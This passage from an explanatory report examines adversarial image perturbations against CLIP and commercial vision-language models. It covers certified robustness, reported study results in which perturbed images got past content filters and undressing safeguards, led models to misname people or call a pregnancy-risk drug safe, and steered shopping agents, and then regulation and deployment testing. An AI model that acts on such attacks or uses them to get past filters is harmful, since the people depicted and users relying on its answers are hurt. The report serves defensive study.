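The proof considers the worst classifier possible. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p before the move, the one that loses most is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. Its probability for that label falls to

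Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the network. A denoiser placed in front of the encoder simply counts as part of f, and spoiled gradients don't matter because the proof doesn't involve an attack.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The smallest change an ordinary image file can store in each value is one brightness level, or 1/255. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by that much gives a perturbation of length √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52, which is nearly five times R. If the change is spread evenly, the certificate covers only about a fifth of a brightness level per value.

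This gap means that the certificate can't rule out a successful attack at 1/255, though such an attack may still fail. The operator could close the gap with more noise, but at p = 0.9 that would take a σ of about 1.19, which is more than the whole range from black to white and would leave few objects recognisable. With σ at 0.25, the top label would need a probability so high that the classifier returned any other label only about six times in ten billion.

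In practice, nobody can verify a probability that high by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies of a picture all receive the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95, still below 1.52. At the speed Su and Balogh measured for plain CLIP, processing those copies would take about six minutes per picture.

### Certificates for labels written later

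CLIP is harder to certify because users can write new labels at any time, and each new list creates a new classifier to certify. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) presents a shortcut, Open Vocabulary Certification. It certifies a base set of prompts in the usual way, then treats a classifier with a new prompt as a slightly altered version of a nearby one from that set.

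Suppose the old classifier gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies, and the new one disagrees with it on at most a share ζ. The new classifier then gives that label to at least p − ζ of the copies, so its radius is at least

σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

With p = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ζ = 0.02, the radius shrinks only from 0.32 to 0.29. Showing that a disagreement is rare takes fewer samples than estimating p afresh. The noisy copies' embeddings don't depend on the labels, so the program can store and reuse them. With this caching, the method certifies new prompts about a hundred times as fast. It doesn't enlarge the certified radius, so the gap at 1/255 remains.

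### Can a certificate protect the wrong thing?

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that always gives the same label has an unlimited certified radius. In a more realistic case, a system might keep its answer when the picture's content has changed enough that the answer should change.

This problem is hard to avoid with Euclidean certificates. A certificate large enough to cover a change of 4/255 in every value would also cover turning twelve pixels from black to white, which could erase the decimal point in a photographed price or dose. This is hardly a concern for a certificate with a radius of 0.32, but that radius is too small to cover the faint patterns that attackers use. An l-infinity certificate would fit the threat better, since a limit of 4/255 never allows a black pixel to become white. *Certified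 Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* suggests that other kinds of noise might give guarantees for other kinds of perturbation.

The same objection applies to encoders that resist perturbations without a certificate. Xing and colleagues added random noise to ordinary pictures and found that it changed CLIP's embeddings orders of magnitude less after adversarial fine-tuning. They argue that this lower sensitivity makes the encoder less expressive. FARE kept more of the original sensitivity than TeCoA and also does better on unchanged pictures.

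But robust training is meant to make an encoder insensitive to noise, and this does harm only if the encoder also becomes insensitive to changes that matter. Tests with random noise can't show whether it has. A more useful test would make small but meaningful changes, such as a different digit on a label or a small lesion in a scan, and check whether the encoder still distinguishes the changed images from the originals.

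## What harm could perturbed images do in real use?

Perturbed images could mislead people who trust a model's description of a picture, get banned material past filters, and steer what shopping assistants recommend. Researchers have done all three with commercial products. A search up to December 2026 found no documented case outside research.

The harm depends on who supplies the picture, who suffers from the mistake and whether anyone else looks at the picture.

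| Case | Who supplies the picture | Who is harmed | Must the change be hard to see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks a chatbot about a picture | Whoever posted it | The user, or the person shown | Yes, for most viewers |
| A filter misses banned content | The uploader | Viewers, or the person shown | No, the content only has to stay recognisable |
| A search index returns a planted item | A seller or spammer | People searching, and rival sellers | Partly, since it should pass for a normal listing |
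| An agent acts on a web page | A seller or advertiser | The agent's user | Only if someone may check later |
| A vehicle or medical system misreads its input | Someone with access to the scene, camera or records | Passengers or patients | Depends on who else is looking |

### Borrowing a model's authority

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested four kinds of misuse: spreading false claims, misidentifying people, evading content filters and manipulating product advice. In each, the attacker gets a trusted model to assert or approve something that people or platforms would not accept from the attacker directly.

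The attack changes what the model detects in an image without bypassing its safety training. The model still follows its rules and accurately reports what it detects, but that isn't what the image shows. Training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help if the perturbation makes the request look harmless. The attack also depends on users trusting the model, since they wouldn't believe one known to give false answers.

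Zhang and colleagues work out what is possible by imagining an attacker who can show people one picture and the model another. A perturbation can't do anything that this attacker couldn't. No picture will make a chatbot with access to the news answer "who died today?" with the name of a living celebrity. But suppose the attacker also writes the question. People see a headline about a billionaire's death, the model receives what amounts to a portrait of Elon Musk, and the question is "who is it?" The model correctly answers that it is Musk, and people take this as news of his death.

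The team attacked several public CLIP encoders with ordinary PGD, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 in most tests. They chose an old method to establish a lower bound on what an attacker can do. The next table shows their results for false claims and misidentified people.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
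| Gemini 3 | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

For the first column, Zhang and colleagues perturbed eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to match the text "fake news". They then asked each model five times whether the event was real. (Gemini's figure in this column comes from its image-generating version, and the other two from Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

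These rates may overstate the attack's effect, because a perturbed photograph has been altered. ChatGPT's answer for the Moon landing picture was that it "appears altered / synthetic". In another test, the team showed models an original beside its perturbed copy, and the models could identify the manipulated one from its visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore be reactions to the noise rather than the target text. Perturbing the same photographs towards an unrelated target would show how many are.

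The medical test doesn't have this problem. The team perturbed a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Qwen and Llama each called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the medicine and gave a warning. The attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, probably because the models could read the name on the box. Many people would notice a change that large. In a single example without a label to read, the team perturbed a picture of a death cap mushroom to match an edible species, and Grok endorsed eating it.

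### Naming the wrong person

The other two columns come from photographs of ten celebrities, each perturbed towards each of the other nine. Hiding a person's identity was much easier than making the models name a chosen other person. The models almost never named the chosen person at 4/255, but did so 56% to 78% of the time at 16/255.

There are no figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people in pictures, but they do not decline reliably. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed a screenshot of a newspaper report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models said in every attempt that the article was about Elon Musk, even though the headline named Ahn.

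A reverse image search may not correct the mistake. Google's returned results about Musk for a perturbed photograph of Donald Trump. The text accompanying a picture helps more. An attack that perturbed only the photograph in a news article failed on every model, and it also failed when the question asked what the article said about the person.

Long answers can also reveal the attack. When the team perturbed a picture of the painkiller Tylenol to match Roaccutane, Grok warned against taking it in pregnancy, then mentioned Roaccutane by name. An attentive user would notice the name, but a one-sentence answer contains no such clue.

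### Getting past filters

To test filters, Zhang and colleagues perturbed ten explicit photographs to match pictures of toys, producing 100 images. Two commercial detectors had flagged the originals with over 98% confidence on average, but both rated all 100 perturbed images as neutral. Three image generators that had refused to redraw the originals as cartoons accepted 70% to 100% of the perturbed versions, depending on the generator and the type of toy.

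Perturbed images can harm the people they depict. xAI's image generator rejected every request to remove the clothing of women in AI-generated photographs, but accepted the same requests for men. After researchers perturbed the photographs of women so that their embeddings matched those of men, it accepted 81% of the requests. Google's generator refused to depict public figures smoking by a pool, but accepted 86% of those requests after perturbation. The researchers checked 15% of the outputs and found that most still showed the real subject accurately. They think this happens because the part of the system that judges a request relies on the embedding, while the part that draws the output uses the visible picture.

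An attacker might also perturb a harmless picture so that a filter matches it to banned material, and the platform removes it or penalises whoever reposts it. The study tested only evasion, but its method isn't specific to evasion.

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI in February 2026 and had received no reply when they published.

### Planted search results

A search index is vulnerable wherever strangers can add to it, as on marketplaces and social networks. In the hubness attack, one perturbed photograph became the top result for most captions in a test collection. In real use, people would soon notice the same irrelevant picture everywhere, but the paper on this attack also describes a subtler version in which the image appears only in searches on a chosen subject, such as cars. Known methods for suppressing items that naturally turn up too often did not stop this version,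 even though it was not designed to evade them.

Attackers already have motives to use such images. Music services constantly fight people who manipulate them into playing particular songs, and a seller gains from appearing in more product searches. The perturbation also leaves the advertisement itself intact, so the attacker keeps full control of what people see.

### Agents that shop

In the ETH Zurich team's product tests, the models recommended products but did not buy them. All the models tested preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, then switched to the cheaper watch after the team perturbed its picture to match a Rolex. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended a toy watch made of candy from a page of smartwatches, calling it "more premium" than the others. An even smaller change, of 4/255, to the picture of an Apple Watch made most models recommend a rival product.

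*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) studied agents that choose what to buy from a screenshot. Each of the 200 test pages showed a cheap item and an expensive one, and the agent was told to buy the cheapest. The attack changed only the picture of the expensive item, by up to 8/255, and left its price visible. The table shows how often each model chose the expensive item.

| What the seller adds | Mobile-Agent-v2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
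|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The words "Best Deal" | 32% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| A pop-up | 45% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| A perturbation | 82% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

The researchers had access to the weights of Mobile-Agent-v2, an open phone agent, when they attacked it. The commercial models date from 2024 and only had to output a click location for a single screenshot. Qian and Kang also assumed that the attacker knows the page layout, but a seller may not know the layout of a live site that changes. These rates therefore don't predict how often a current agent would buy the wrong thing.

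The attack's success rate fell from 82% on CLIP to 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. This was a small supplementary test, and only the attack on CLIP was white-box, so the results don't show that the other encoders are more robust.

An agent's other inputs matter as much as its encoder. An agent that received the page's code along with the screenshot chose the expensive item 52% of the time. One that received only the code chose it 13% of the time, probably because of other errors, since a perturbation can't affect an agent that never receives the image. Checking the price separately before buying reduced the attack's success rate on Mobile-Agent-v2 from 82% to 12%, but accuracy on normal pages fell from 96% to 88%. A robust CLIP encoder alone reduced the success rate only to 58%.

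The wording of the user's instruction also affected how often the attack succeeded. In a supplementary test, it succeeded about 68% of the time when the user set a strict limit of $50, and 95% when the user asked for "the best deal ASAP". With a vague request, the choice depends more on how the model interprets the picture.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) built 200 adversarial tasks for agents in realistic web environments. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 67% of the time by perturbing less than 5% of a page's pixels. In some set-ups, letting the agent reflect or explore several plans made the attacks more successful, because it gave the perturbed image more chances to influence a decision.

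### Traffic lights and medical scans

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives a simple white-box example. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", Google's PaliGemma 2 answers "stop". A few steps into optimising the perturbation, "stop" was still 3.7 times as likely as "go", but by the end "go" was about 3,400 times as likely as "stop".

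A classifier with two labels can only mistake one for the other, but a language model can produce any word. NVIDIA also made PaliGemma 2 output "eject". Software that expects one of two answers may behave unpredictably when it receives a third.

The example is far from showing that an attacker could cause a road accident. The attacker had the model's weights, knew the exact question and could change every pixel of the photograph. Someone who can change every pixel of a car's camera feed has already broken into the car. An attacker outside the car would need something like a printed sticker. NVIDIA found such patches so sensitive to position and lighting that they would probably fail, although optimising them over many viewing conditions makes them more reliable.

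Perturbations can make models misread chest X-rays, but most scans go straight from a hospital's own machine to its own software, so an outsider would first have to get into the hospital's systems. The risk is greater when the person submitting the image gains from a wrong reading, as in an insurance claim, or when patients ask a chatbot about images they found online.

### Has it happened outside research?

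For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. The vast majority differed from anything in the detector's training data. In the few others they examined closely, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

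Four years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites that work to say there is no evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to hide a network intrusion.

People do alter pictures to get past filters, but the changes are easy to see. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from two Chinese platforms and found over 4,000 pornographic advertisements that had evaded at least one of four commercial or open detectors. Of these, 35.6% evaded all four. The advertisers had blurred the pictures, added noise or texture, or removed the colour. One campaign used 1,325 such images.

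The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for most crimes. A victim would see only an ordinary-looking picture and a wrong answer, and chatbots give wrong answers often enough that few people would suspect an attack. To confirm one, a platform would have to keep the original file and test it for a perturbation. Still, a large campaign would produce many similar errors, and somebody would probably have noticed.

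### Do attackers have easier means?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had worked on subtle alterations that make a self-driving car miss the sign, but an attacker can knock it over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

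In many of the cases above, the attacker likewise doesn't need a small perturbation. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the poor picture. A spammer can design an image from scratch instead of perturbing an existing one. A false caption or an edited photograph is often enough to spread a rumour.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker chooses whichever method takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam detection, for example, combines machine learning with other methods, and its first layers are meant to block attacks that need many queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise point out in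 *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, while companies use it as one part of a longer pipeline.

Zhang and colleagues reply that chatbots have created the case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find. Someone who doubts a picture on a social network can now ask an assistant about it. The assistant is supposed to catch a false caption, and an obviously doctored picture would make the user suspicious of the answer. A perturbation corrupts the assistant's answer without giving the user a reason to doubt it.

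Qian and Kang found that the perturbation also worked better against shopping agents, succeeding about twice as often as visible text or pop-ups on the commercial models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they optimised the perturbation but not the wording of the text. But a marketplace can ban "Best Deal" banners with a simple rule, whereas a seller who perturbs a picture can deny it because the picture looks normal.

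An attacker can also make many perturbed pictures, test them on a private account and post the ones that work. Each attempt takes little effort, so even a low success rate is enough if the failed pictures look like ordinary photographs.

If an automated system processes a picture and nobody looks at it, the attacker doesn't need to hide anything, and visible text may work just as well. A small perturbation is most useful when people see the picture but not how the model interpreted it, or when someone may investigate later. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that subtle changes give an attacker deniability and more time before discovery. They considered these benefits helpful but not required, which is probably still right for most attackers.

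Attackers may turn to perturbations when a platform blocks easier methods. In late 2025, users got Grok to produce millions of sexualised images just by asking. X then tightened its filters for pictures of women, and the perturbations defeated those stricter filters in 81% of requests. The first real case is therefore most likely to involve image filters or marketplaces, where attackers already have a motive, can upload what they like and can keep trying. Road signs are a less likely target because knocking one over is still easier than perturbing it.

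## What should be required before deployment, and what research is under way?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American guidance sets a measurable level of robustness that an image encoder must reach, so developers have to decide for themselves which attacks to test and what result is good enough.

### What European law requires

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, border control or medical devices. Article 15 requires providers to make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

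Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a minimum accuracy, and it asks the Commission only to encourage benchmarks. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the robustness they have tested. But the robustness figure depends heavily on the test, because a weak attack can make a model look more than twice as robust as a strong one does.

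Good results on blurred or badly lit pictures don't show that a system can resist attackers either. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attackers in the next, much as machine-learning researchers separate natural from adversarial robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms to the research.

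Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market before the relevant date needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A company could therefore start selling a product with an undefended CLIP encoder in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged.

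Another EU rule, a prohibition that applies from 2 December 2026, may affect perturbed images sooner. It covers AI systems intended to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, those safeguards must take account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". Uploading a perturbed image does not modify the provider's system, so it arguably falls within that description, but courts have not had time to interpret the phrase. Providers should also correct circumvention that others report to them, where that is reasonable. The ETH Zurich team told xAI in February that perturbed photographs could get undressing requests past its filter.

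### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, Europe's standards bodies, are supposed to provide the technical detail. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is a draft standard written to support the part of Article 15 on attackers. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A printed sticker might not fit that definition, but the draft's term "model evasion" is broad enough to include one.

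The draft standard has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. Its stated aim is to provide objective criteria for judging measures. Providers may substitute other measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify this in their documentation. A single numerical limit would make little sense because the standard covers both screening job applicants' CVs and analysing medical scans. A more workable rule would require each provider to state the perturbation budget, the attack and the attacker's access, so that others could judge the result.

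CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for this draft, *prEN 18282*, lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to let AI Act standards skip the final vote after a successful consultation (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If a standard skips the vote, comments from the consultation go into its next version, so the first version may keep weaknesses that reviewers already pointed out.

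### American guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the most detailed official guide to these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Following it is voluntary. The guide does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, and it deliberately does not cover how an organisation should decide whether to deploy a system.

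It is more useful as advice on testing. Vassilev and colleagues want the inventors of a defence to attack it themselves and to report its robustness and trade-offs together. They consider adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, to be promising defences. They also cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, which is a reason to distrust any detector that seems to solve the problem with little computation.

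NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST (2026) released an outline for discussion at a January workshop. It covers the version for predictive AI, the category that includes image classifiers.

### What do the AI companies disclose?

Most attack results that large AI companies publicise concern prompt injection, in which a web page, document or picture contains instructions that the model wrongly follows. A perturbed image can fool a model without instructions by changing how the model interprets the image.

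Anthropic's summaries of agentic-safety tests for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both list malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations and prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, but only with a feature called Auto Mode switched on. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

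Perturbed pictures made Opus 5 describe the wrong image in 75.6% of Jia and colleagues' trials. This doesn't conflict with the 2.0% result, which concerns a different failure, following a planted instruction. But a customer can't infer from the 2.0% that the model reads pictures reliably.

OpenAI and Google had published less about prompt injection when VentureBeat compared the three companies on an earlier generation of models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but didn't show how attack success grew with repeated attempts. Google's report on Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but didn't give absolute attack success rates. None of this shows whether the companies also test perturbed pixels.

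A provider could run a white-box attack on its own encoder and publish the results without revealing the weights. The report could give the success rate at perturbation sizes of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the number of optimisation steps, and the rule for counting an attack as successful. Outsiders can run only transfer and query attacks, which may miss weaknesses that someone with the weights would find.

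### A worked example: filtering uploads with CLIP

Suppose a social network wants to block banned pictures using the public CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder with its own small classifier on top. Content moderation isn't among the AI Act's high-risk uses, so Article 15 wouldn't normally apply, and the company would have to set its own conditions for deployment.

Strangers supply the pictures, and some of them want to get banned content through. They can open new accounts and try again. Their changes can be visible, as long as viewers still recognise the content. The company should therefore test perturbation sizes well beyond those that people would fail to notice, for instance 4, 8, 16 and 32/255. It should also test blurring, added noise and colour removal, which advertisers already use to evade filters.

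Attackers can download the encoder. They don't have the company's classifier, but keeping it private gives very little protection, because a perturbation can move a banned picture's embedding close to that of a toy, as in the ETH Zurich tests, and any reasonable classifier would label that embedding safe.

The main test should therefore be a white-box attack on the whole service, including resizing, compression and any detector, in which a picture has to pass every check at once. Testers should try several harmless targets and keep optimising until the success rate stops rising. They should attack the exact version that will run, because companies often store weights with fewer digits to save computation, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can make a model more vulnerable.

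With plain CLIP, the filter would almost certainly fail this test. With a FARE encoder, a comparable filter was right about 75% of the time at 8/255. If each attempt has a chance m of getting through, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If a filter misses a quarter of attacks (m = 0.25), the chance that at least one of four attempts gets through is 68%. Adding a second, independent filter with the same miss rate would lower m to 0.0625 and the chance to 23%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an attacker who knows both encoders can fool them with one perturbation.

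The company can make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker by checking new uploads for near-copies of recently rejected ones. Two perturbed copies of the same picture, each within ε of the original, differ by at most 2ε in any value, which is 16 brightness levels when ε is 8/255. The check would therefore catch many second attempts, unless the attacker also crops or rotates the picture. It wouldn't catch someone who perfected the perturbation offline and succeeded the first time.

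What the filter's answer triggers matters as much as its accuracy:

| Filter's answer | Automatic action | Harm if the answer is wrong | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, few viewers | Publish | A few people see banned content | Reports from users |
| Safe, spreading quickly | Pause further spread | Many people see it | Human review |
| Banned | Hide for now | An innocent user loses a post | Human review before any penalty |
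| Matches known illegal material | Hide and preserve the file | Police may investigate an innocent person | Human review before any report |

Many systems, such as a phishing detector described by Vassilev and colleagues, send people only the cases in which the model is unsure. This works poorly against perturbations, which can make a model confident and wrong, so the company should instead choose pictures for review by how many people are about to see them. If a service gets a million pictures a day and 0.5% of them spread widely, reviewers would have 5,000 to check. At 20 seconds each, that would take about 28 hours, or roughly a day's work for four people.

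Based on these figures, the company could use a robust CLIP encoder for a first sort, with people checking the cases above, but it shouldn't let the encoder decide alone.

### Does keeping the encoder secret help?

Secrecy does slow attackers down, since fooling a commercial model takes a much larger budget than a white-box attack on CLIP. But this protection can disappear with a new release or a better choice of surrogates, as Claude's did between 2025 and 2026. Attackers can also use the service's answers to refine an attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks of this kind on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, although the attack on ImageBind took about 19,000.

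Auguste Kerckhoffs set out a rule for cryptography in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An encoder's weights make a bad key because, while a key should be easy to replace after a leak, replacing an encoder means recomputing every stored embedding and retesting everything built on it.

A company that starts from a public encoder gets little protection from keeping its own weights secret unless it retrains all of them. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, full retraining stopped most perturbations made on the public version, while the lighter LoRA method stopped very few. Full retraining is a worthwhile extra obstacle, but the decision to deploy should still rest on the white-box result, because it measures the robustness that remains if the weights leak or somebody finds a good surrogate.

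### Who pays for research on this?

The largest American effort was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which the military research agency DARPA announced in 2019. It aimed to find defences that work against broad classes of attack rather than single attacks, and to test them in realistic conditions. It also funded shared tools, including a test platform called Armory and work on IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses.

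NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list Dioptra and TrojAI among current projects. Dioptra is a software platform for testing AI systems and could host tests with perturbed images. TrojAI tests detectors of models that have been tampered with through their training data, so it concerns poisoning rather than changes to a finished model's input.

The American foundation Open Philanthropy also made several university grants for research on adversarial robustness in 2021, including one to Matthias Hein in Tübingen, who later helped develop FARE.

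Shared benchmarks remain a weak point. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results routinely can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers under a standard set of attacks, has helped since 2020. But its tests assume a fixed list of labels and access to the weights, so it can't directly rank encoders whose users write their own labels, or commercial models whose weights are secret.

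### Robust encoders or safeguards around them?

One reason to fund robust encoders as a public resource is that many developers use the same encoders, so training one once can benefit every product that uses it. Developers can replace the original CLIP encoder with FARE without retraining the rest of the system. Training a robust encoder from scratch, as Wang and colleagues did with ΔCLIP, takes a week on a large cluster, which a small moderation company can't afford. Publishing the weights doesn't lower the measured robustness, because white-box tests already assume that the attacker has them.

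Others would spend the money on safeguards around the model, and Qian and Kang's shopping test is good evidence for this. A separate price check protected the agent far better than a robust CLIP encoder did, though both defences reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Such a safeguard can also stop misleading banners and other tricks that don't involve perturbations, which are the ones real attackers are known to use. A public encoder may also become outdated quickly, now that some developers train their own. Adversarial training could be much more expensive for models like ImageBind, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may become prohibitively so as the combinations of input types multiply.

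For a shopping agent, the safeguard is the better first investment, but the shop or the agent's developer already has a reason to pay for it because it protects their own product. No company has the same reason to train an encoder that its competitors can download for free, or to maintain a benchmark that might expose flaws in its own products. Public and philanthropic money therefore does more good when spent on encoders and shared benchmarks, where it doesn't replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

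The balance also depends on whether a second source of evidence exists. A shopping agent can look up the price in the page's code, but a moderation filter often has only the pixels, and the only independent check may be a person reviewing the image. In that case, each attack that a better encoder stops is one that a reviewer doesn't have to catch in time.
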